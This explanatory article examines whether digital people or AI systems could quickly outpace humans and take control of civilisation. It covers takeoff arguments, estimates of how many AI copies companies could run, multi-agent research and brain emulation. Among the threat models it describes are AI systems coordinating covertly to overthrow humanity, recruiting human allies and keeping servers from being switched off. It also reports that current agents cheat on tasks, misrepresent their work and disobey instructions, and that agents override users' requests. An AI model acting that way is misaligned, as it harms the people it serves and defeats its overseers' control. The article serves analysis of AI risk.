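# Whether digital people or AI systems could quickly outpace humans and take over decisions about the future of civilisation

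## The claim that new minds could take over the future, and its parts

Humans make nearly all the decisions that steer civilisation today. A number of philosophers, computer scientists and essayists have argued that this could change soon after the arrival of digital minds, which are minds that run on computers. A digital mind could be a digital person, meaning a mind like a human's running as software, or an AI system that isn't a copy of anyone's brain. They argue that such minds could go from roughly human ability to far greater power within years or less, and that the direction of civilisation would from then on depend on their decisions.

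In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a July 2021 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that because software is easy to copy and can run at different speeds, digital people would bring unprecedented economic growth, to the point where "humans as we know them" would no longer be the main force in the world. According to the companion *Digital People FAQ*, their numbers and speed would make digital people the dominant political and military players, and they would probably decide what life was like for biological humans. Karnofsky expected this even if digital people were not conscious, because unconscious copies of skilled workers would be just as productive. The outcome could be very good or very bad. The early years might settle which, according to the final section of the original post, because people who never age, in surroundings that somebody can reprogram,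 could keep one government or ideology in place for a very long time.

In 2022 Karnofsky considered whether AI systems could defeat humanity in open conflict. The Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the deliberately odd premise that humans keep building AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that for some reason these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky thought human-level skill was enough for them to win, provided their population was large. Earlier writers who expected AI to win had assumed abilities far beyond any human's, such as hacking the world's software or designing overwhelming weapons. In Karnofsky's view, if AI systems matched skilled people in ability, rivalled humanity in number and could earn money to buy more hardware, they could gain more resources than everyone else. Karnofsky compared them to a huge and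 growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Dropping the need for superhuman ability makes the argument easier to accept in one respect, but it adds a difficulty, because a vast population of merely competent minds is dangerous only if its members work toward the same goal without being detected. Karnofsky said little about how they would do this beyond remarking that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other.

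### Where the idea comes from

In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip humans, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments).

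The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also held that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

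Yudkowsky, who later wrote at length on the economics of the idea, acknowledges that many people have since questioned the word "unquestionably". Their doubt is reasonable, because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better the next one will be or how long it will take to build. If each improvement is smaller or takes longer to find than the last, progress will slow down rather than explode.

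The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded Good's paragraph into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reduced Bostrom's core argument to the propositions that an intelligent system whose intelligence grows explosively is likely to gain a decisive advantage over all others, and that a system with that advantage will determine the fate of the world. Emulated brains and computers both count as intelligent systems here, so the argument covers digital people as well as AI. Benthall complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way, which makes the explosion hard to test.

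### What a digital person is, and what an AI agent is

One way to picture a digital person is as a computer simulation of a specific person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to everything in it as the real person would. Karnofsky's illustration starts with the American football player Jerry Rice as he appeared in a late-1990s video game, a crude figure that ran, caught passes and dropped the ball. It then supposes that programmers improve the figure until the simulated Rice jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. A digital person could hold a job by typing on a virtual keyboard connected to the real internet, speak to biological humans by video call, or control a robot body.

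Nobody can yet make a digital person. The most likely route is brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, but neuroscientists do not yet understand brains well enough to try this on a human. Karnofsky still thought that digital people could arrive within decades, because advanced AI might come first and speed up the science.

AI agents, by contrast, already exist. The core of an agent is a model, a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a written request, into an output. Ordinary software around the model lets it call tools, browse the web and run code. The software feeds the results back into the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or fails. An agent therefore works through much the same channels as a human employee who works remotely.

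Developers train a model once and then run it many times. In training, they repeatedly adjust the model's numbers to improve its outputs, using many chips at once. A single training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at universities and leading AI companies. The result is a file, and to run the model a company loads a copy onto some chips and gives it work. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took. Karnofsky compared this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs a user very little to run.

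Each new surgeon needs years of schooling, however many surgeons there are already, whereas a second copy of a trained model needs only hardware. A developer that has just finished training a model already owns or rents the chips used to train it. On Karnofsky's assumptions, those chips could run several hundred million copies of the first human-level system for about a year. Digital people would also need a large initial investment, in brain science and scanning rather than training, after which each copy would need only hardware.

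### Takeoff, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks. Takeoff is the period in which digital minds go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count days to months as fast and years to decades as slow, so a six-month takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's scheme and fast in theirs.

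Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, on the strength of a simple formula that Grace (2014) sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom argued that when AI reaches human level, it attracts money and talent, which increases optimisation power. After a later "crossover", most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays level or falls, the AI's intelligence grows faster and faster.

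Grace did not think the argument held, and pointed out that an ordinary project is far from crossover. If Google made web search 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of that time, and the next improvement would arrive almost no sooner. Google would have to improve nearly everything its employees do before the loop mattered. This was a good objection in 2014, when no product did much of its maker's research, but it depends on the share of AI research that AI can do, which has since changed a great deal.

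A takeoff could give one project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. In the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that only a rapid and unexpected jump in ability would give one project such a lead. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Today's leading companies start from a much higher base, though Christiano's condition still applies to them. Chan and colleagues point out that these companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan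 Project and the Apollo Program combined.

Takeover, the broader term, means that digital minds gain control of the decisions that shape the future, by force or otherwise, in a way humans cannot reverse. A single system with a decisive strategic advantage could take over, and so could millions of digital minds with none dominating the rest.

### The chain of steps

Between the first digital mind of human ability and the loss of human control lie five steps.

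1. *Many fast copies.* One capable digital mind becomes a very large workforce, limited by hardware rather than by birth and education, and its members may think faster than people do.
2. *Self-accelerating progress.* The workforce does research, including research on better digital minds, and the improved minds do the next round. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Pushing against it are the rising difficulty of new ideas, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as training that simply take time.
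3. *Physical capacity.* More minds need more chips, and chips need metal, factories and energy. Karnofsky argued that digital people could do the design work entirely in software and that robots could, in principle, do the mining and manufacturing. Nobody has yet run a mine or a chip industry that way.
4. *Ability turned into control.* Being good at things is different from being in charge. Digital minds would have to come to own property, command equipment, hold office, or direct the people who do.
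5. *Humans too slow to respond.* People either fail to see what is happening or cannot agree on a response in time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to handle new challenges on a timescale far shorter than human institutions were designed for.

A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a group they call economic skeptics. These skeptics may expect human-level AI soon but still think the economy will take decades to change, because of regulation, the slow build-up of robotics and the cost of reorganising firms. They accept the step about copying, and perhaps the one about research, but reject the one about physical capacity.

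Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a related objection with a chain of six conditions for a fast catastrophe. A superintelligent agent must exist. It must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, thereby become capable of catastrophe, and then misuse the capability at once. Luuk mainly disputes that the agent could learn fast enough. Physical experiments take time, whoever designs them, so a superintelligence that needs new physical technology has to wait for its tests. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed about 95 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one. But the simulations assumed that each physical test took 100 times as long, so the result mostly follows from that assumption.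 The assumption is plausible for biology or materials, but Luuk concedes that it is weak for purely digital work such as hacking.

### By force or by consent

A violent takeover depends most on the later steps. The attackers must get hold of physical means, win control despite resistance, and reach safety before anyone switches off the servers they run on. They need not build their own robots. Karnofsky imagined AI systems recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them, or using military equipment that humans had already put under AI control. The attackers also need large numbers, unless they are so much more capable than humans that a few would be enough. Self-accelerating progress would help them, but human-level systems could also multiply by earning money and renting more computers. The speed of progress matters mainly because it affects how much time humans have to intervene.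 *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which is too quick for any human intervention, from a soft one, which leaves people significant room to intervene. Enough digital minds must also want a violent takeover and cooperate in it, a requirement the chain does not include. Karnofsky assumed this to ask what would follow.

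A peaceful takeover requires many capable copies whose abilities gain them control through purchases, employment and delegation, without any attack or common plan. Humans supply much of the physical capacity themselves because it is profitable. The *Digital People FAQ* describes such a takeover in a scenario that Karnofsky admits is on the optimistic side. Tens of thousands of people have themselves copied, and the law grants the copies full rights. The copies take jobs, marry, have digital children and copy themselves, until they far outnumber biological humans. If relations stay friendly, biological humans enjoy medicine far beyond today's, while digital people make the important decisions.

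Faster progress would make such a scenario unfold faster, but it isn't essential. The scenario also requires only a mild form of human slowness, since people could lose control without being caught off guard if they left things as they are until they could no longer go back. When this happens through many separate choices to rely on AI, without any single seizure of power, it is called gradual disempowerment.

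Chan and colleagues report that in late 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the companies that develop them, and the best agents complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The agents also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and people still have to step in where they fail. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

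## Copying minds and running them faster

Raising and training a human researcher takes about two decades, and employers can't shorten this much by spending more. A copy of a trained model needs only hardware, so the number of software workers can grow as fast as the supply of chips, which has been growing much faster than any human population. Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, noted in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025.

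### Karnofsky's calculation

The claim that a developer could run several hundred million copies on its training chips comes from a footnote on Cold Takes. Karnofsky based the inputs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. In the footnote, training the first such system takes 10³⁰ operations (an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Spending the training budget a second time, on running copies, gives:

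10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

This is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky wrote that this number is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system from a single training run. He also assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate for running, but leaving the training figure unchanged, would cut the result to 30 million copies. But Karnofsky pointed out that using Cotra's central figures throughout would give more copies, because they imply a later and much larger training run, which would leave the developer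 with more chips to run copies on.

The 300 million years are also an amount of work, so the number of copies the chips could run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If it lasted a year, they could run 300 million, but a three-month run would have needed four times as many chips, which could run 1.2 billion. Chips usually waste more of their capacity when running a model than when training one, which would lower these figures. Epoch AI assumes that they use only 5% to 30% of their capacity when running a model.

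### Counting workers in tokens

In 2022 nobody could measure what a human-level system would cost to run, because nothing close to one existed. Newer estimates start from real models. A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it uses tokens for its private reasoning as well as for its answers. Dividing the tokens a company can produce in a day by the tokens a model needs for one day's worth of human work gives a number of workers. Chan and colleagues do this for OpenAI:

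10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The method, and much of the evidence for 10¹³ (10 trillion), come from Epoch AI. Denain, Ho and Sevilla used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models. Those chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for customers who reach the model through their own software, which gave 20 trillion. Their median estimate was 19 trillion, and Chan and colleagues use the round figure of 10 trillion.

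The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. One estimate uses the speed of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. Another uses GPT-5, which typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. That comes to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

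For AI research in particular, Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's day. That is the average models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of research tasks by Wijk and colleagues. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, Chan and colleagues estimate that AI systems could supply the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands.

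However, the 500,000 tokens the models used equal a day of research only if the models got as much done as a researcher would have in a day. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI moves every chip now serving customers to research, and the range of 2 million to 200 million doesn't account for any error in the 10¹³ figure.

Other ways of counting give smaller numbers. If each AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, which Epoch AI puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same OpenAI chips could run only about 100,000 workers. With Karnofsky's lower figure of 10¹⁴, they could run about a million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world. It allots each worker 57.6 million tokens a month, nearly six times as much per working day as Chan and colleagues do,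 and one of its methods counts only the work that customers already pay for. Most of these figures are still well above the roughly 10,000 people who, by Epoch AI's count, work at the leading AI companies combined.

### Many slow minds or fewer fast ones

The work of 20 million researchers could come from a smaller number of copies running faster. Chips that produce 10¹³ tokens a day produce about 116 million every second. Their owner can divide that output among many slow copies or fewer fast ones, and the total work stays roughly the same.

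If a researcher's eight-hour day is equivalent to 500,000 tokens, the researcher works at about 17 tokens per second. Current models are faster. The inputs used by 01.me imply 100 tokens per second, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem implies a lower figure. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved this question about the equations of fluid motion, which had been open for roughly 90 years. According to figures quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), the company used about 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, each averaged 41 tokens per second, including any time spent waiting for programs to finish.

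Applied to the estimate by Chan and colleagues, these speeds give the following options for the same chips:

| Speed of each copy | Copies running at once | Work per copy in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tokens per second (human pace) | 6.7 million | 3 researcher-days |
| 41 tokens per second | 2.8 million | 7 researcher-days |
| 100 tokens per second | 1.2 million | 17 researcher-days |
| 1,000 tokens per second (hypothetical) | 120,000 | 170 researcher-days |

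Even at human pace, a copy does three researcher-days of work every 24 hours because it doesn't sleep. Two-thirds of the 20 million "researchers" are therefore the same copies working evening and night shifts. At 100 tokens per second, a copy would do a year of a researcher's work in about two weeks.

Running AI copies faster raises the cost of each token. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many copies at once. With fewer, faster copies, each fetch serves fewer of them, so total output falls. Companies therefore usually run many copies at moderate speed.

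Speed still helps with work that has to be done in steps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Faster minds would shorten the thinking in each round, but not the tests. Where work splits up easily, running more minds works as well as running faster ones and costs less. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, says in an interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, that one agent gives better answers if it thinks for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for a reply, so OpenAI runs many agents at once. Brown accepts that this is less efficient, because no single agent sees the whole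 problem.

Digital people would face the same trade-off. To help judge the combined value of speed and numbers, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary AI company with the same total computing as today's leading companies, but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to achieve far less than today's leaders should also expect a huge, fast automated staff to increase a company's progress greatly.

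### What copies have in common

A company can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow, whereas it can hire an outstanding engineer only once. Karnofsky imagined each copy with the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, programmer or trader. Trammell points out that new copies also need no introduction to the job, because they can start with the same trained model and the same working context, meaning the documents, instructions and results the model is working from. If one agent has spent a day studying a large program, its owner can make a thousand agents that start with everything it learned. Trammell adds that AI systems doing research will presumably not leave to found a rival company, as human researchers often do.

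They may also be cheap. Epoch AI estimated that, at 2025 prices, debugging that would take a programmer an hour and cost $50 to $100 in wages cost $1 to $10 when GPT-5 could do it.

The largest gain could come from shared learning. A human surgeon who learns from a mistake can tell colleagues about it, but they still have to practise for themselves. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AI copies could pick up missing skills very quickly if they learned on the job and pooled the results. Today's systems do this only in a limited way. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so agents share what they find through written notes rather than a shared memory. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, keep a common folder of notes. Software shows the folder's index page to every new agent at the start. Lin calls the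 early results promising.

### Weak points of the estimate

Tokens measure activity, and activity can grow much faster than results. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, objected that this records how long agents run rather than how much useful research they produce, and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The futurist Ramez Naam draws attention to a wider gap. OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, according to Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*

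Part of that gap probably reflects a shortage of chips for experiments, which better agents alone would not fix. Another part may be that few people seem to have learned how to keep a large number of agents busy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher spent over $600 a day on running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000. None of this refutes Chan and colleagues, whose figure of 20 million researchers refers to hypothetical systems that already match human experts, not to OpenAI's present workforce.

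They also assume that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's models, and it may well cost more. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. The price of GPT-6 Astra, from the bill of $15 million that Willison works out for 300 billion tokens, is $50. Prices include profit, so they are a rough guide to costs, but if costs rose fivefold too, the 20 million would shrink to 4 million. A dearer model can make up for some of this by wasting fewer tokens. When Lin compared two Anthropic models as planners for the same project, Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 and still ran up a slightly smaller planning bill. (The cheaper agents working under it used several times as many tokens, so the project as a whole cost more.)

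The cost of running AI at a given level of ability also falls after that level is first reached. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed score has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the test, partly through better chips but largely through better software. The first expert-level systems could therefore be few and expensive, then become numerous within about a year on much the same hardware.

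Identical copies share the same blind spots, so if one misreads a result, a thousand others probably will too, and asking them to check each other's work adds little. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Trammell considers today's lack of variety a severe but fixable limitation, because developers can retrain copies to think differently far more easily than anyone can change a human brain. Cursor already gets some variety by giving reviewing agents different models, training or amounts of information, and Lin reports that the reviewers together caught more than any one did alone.

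An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 480,000 of them need around 340 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. Doubling the workforce without better software would double that. Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing to run models and the rest to train them and do experiments. If it used all of its chips to run automated researchers, none would be left to test their ideas.

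### Large teams of agents at work

The estimates assume that a million copies do a million times the work of one. That is about right for many independent jobs, such as answering customers' letters, but it can overstate progress when copies research the same problem, because several may make the same discovery.

The Navier–Stokes proof is the most impressive evidence that very large teams of AI agents can work. According to *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a post on noze's company blog, OpenAI let its agents run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and put them into groups whose members could write to each other but not to other groups. The successful group sent 2.7 million messages. Patel estimates that the 130 billion tokens it used in 88 hours equal 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking. If a person thinks the equivalent of 500,000 tokens a day, the figure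 is closer to 1,000 years.

It is harder to tell how much the teamwork contributed. OpenAI credits the attempt partly to a large improvement in the model itself, and it has published no comparison with a smaller team given the same number of tokens. Brown told Patel that the science of teams this large is still poor. OpenAI also began after hearing rumours of a solution. The rumours turned out to be about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI. OpenAI said it was unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models.

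Smaller experiments allow a cleaner comparison between agents working together and agents working alone. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles, and set them puzzles that require working out unfamiliar rules. A team matched the success rate of about four times as many agents working alone, and larger teams had a bigger advantage, though even the best results were only around 8% of puzzles solved. In another task, four agents working together wrote a program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy in 1,957 bytes. The best human entry took 2,461 bytes, and the best of four agents working separately took 3,160. When one agent shared a breakthrough, the whole group could build on it. But working alone could be better where computing was scarce or the agents had no clear measure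 of progress. Much research lacks such a measure. Although a mathematician can check a proof, a scientist choosing a research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good one.

The way AI agents are organised matters as much as their number. Lin had two versions of Cursor's system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and the same amount of time. With one of the models, the older system made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, but its agents altered the same files in incompatible ways over 70,000 times before Lin's team stopped the run, and they built three separate packages for one component. The newer system had planners to divide up the work, workers to carry it out and a neutral agent to settle conflicts. It had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. After four hours, it had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending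 on the combination of models, compared with 11% to 77% for the older system. It eventually passed all the tests with every combination.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who had to share something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Agents overrode other users' requests, and larger teams tended to stall. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. So copies of a model may exchange information easily, but they will not work towards the same goal if their instructions differ.

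Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem with ordinary machines. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of models follow the same laws as networks of computers, and that the structure of the task determines how much a larger team helps. The best-known law of this kind is Amdahl's:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

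Here N is the number of workers and s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If s is 5%, a hundred workers finish about 17 times as fast as one, and a million finish 20 times as fast. On such a task, nearly all of the 20 million researchers would be unnecessary, and their owner would do better to run fewer of them faster.

Naam concludes from the available data that extra agents mostly make AI faster rather than more intelligent, and that the gains on harder problems soon level off. Park and colleagues have at least one counterexample, a task that a team solved reliably but no single agent could solve. Naam has a stronger case for doubting that anyone can extend results from small teams to a billion agents, though the same doubt applies to his own curves. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with machines will cause a large one-time jump in how many can usefully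 work together. After that, the limit would rise only as methods of dividing and combining the work improve. Trammell proposes finding this limit by giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when the added agents start repeating work that others have done.

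## Digital people: emulated brains and the society they could form

Brain emulation, the most likely route to digital people, has to reproduce the processes inside the brain that cause behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the contrasting example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

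### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a three-stage plan for emulating a brain. The paper followed a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computer scientists.

1. *Scanning.* Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would need to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Scanning destroys the brain.
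2. *Translation.* Software corrects distortions in the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It finds the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, and estimates from their appearance how each one works. The result is a database of the brain's parts.
3. *Simulation.* A computer works out, moment by moment, how each part changes in response to the signals it receives. It also simulates a body and surroundings, which would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the brain needs.

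Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared emulation to moving an old program onto a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language the program is written in can do this without knowing how the program works.

The plan assumes that the brain's finest details don't matter. A programmer who emulates an old computer can copy its logic and ignore its electrons, because the electrons affect the result only through the logic. Turbulent water has no similar level at which finer details can be ignored, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence in this respect.

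### How much computing a brain needs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. The earlier year in each pair assumes that computing gets cheaper at the pace of supercomputers, and the later year assumes the pace of ordinary computers.

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
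|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| Firing of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical state of small pieces of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

In the cheapest version, the computer updates 10¹³ connections a hundred times a second, with one operation each:

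10¹³ × 10² × 1 = 10¹⁵ operations per second

In the electrical version, it divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments and updates each one ten thousand times a second, with a thousand operations each time:

10¹⁵ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10²² operations per second

Most people at the workshop expected the answer to lie in the second to fourth rows. Karnofsky, who uses the figures 10¹⁵ and 10²², guessed in the Cold Takes FAQ that 2021 hardware might already be good enough.

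*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong whose author worked out many of the numbers with the AI model Claude. It gives a newer estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, if the software skips idle synapses. Memory then becomes the main limit, and one digital person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At 20,000 chips each, the hardware on which OpenAI ran its models in 2025 could support 24 digital people, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million AI workers on the same hardware.

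### Where the science stands

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. By late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, neuroscientists had finished connectomes only for small animals. They had about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and had mapped the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly and the brain and nerve cord of a male. They had also imaged entire brains of zebrafish larvae and were still correcting the maps. The largest dense map from a mouse covered one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of its brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar piece of human brain, around a millionth of the whole, contained some 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

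The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense has been human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's mistakes another $7–21 billion. AI has since reduced those mistakes enough that, for cubic-millimetre pieces of brain, correction now costs about as much as imaging. The LessWrong memo estimates that scanning a human brain could cost around $4 billion with a technique that swells the tissue until ordinary microscopes can see the synapses. The scan would take about 16,000 microscopes running for a year, and would combine fast optics and a tissue-preparation method that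 laboratories have so far used only separately.

Simulations lag behind the maps. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, moves realistically in a simulated environment, but it cannot learn and doesn't represent any particular worm. Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human has, on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of normal speed. This tested only the computers, since nobody has a human wiring diagram.

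A wiring diagram lacks some of the information needed to emulate a mind, starting with the brain's chemistry. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but reveal little about which molecules it uses, and these affect how strongly it passes on a signal. Most models also leave out the chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain and then scanning the same one, but they have rarely done both. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and in mice the record is about 1%. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep recordings of large brains incomplete, so anyone emulating a human would have to infer how neurons behave from how they look, using rules learned from smaller animals.

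Learning is another gap, and probably a harder one to close. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, partly because the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so the same synapses can't be examined again later. Most simulations therefore keep the connections fixed. Such a digital person might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes but could not remember it afterwards, which would disqualify them from most jobs. Slightly wrong learning rules could be worse than none. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a single genetic variant can change how people think and feel, and the memo's author suspects that a flawed emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane".

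Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 but still have no faithful emulation of it, which shows how wide these gaps are. Even so, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, probably in a few decades.

### Hanson's economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in the most detail what would happen if emulation succeeded. His 1994 essay uses the example of a digital contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would earn a lawyer's wage but would have to pay for a computer to run on. If the wage covers the computer and a life she thinks worth living, she agrees. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer pushes wages down a little, until they reach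 the lowest amount that any digital lawyer will accept. By then her copies have taken much of the work from other lawyers.

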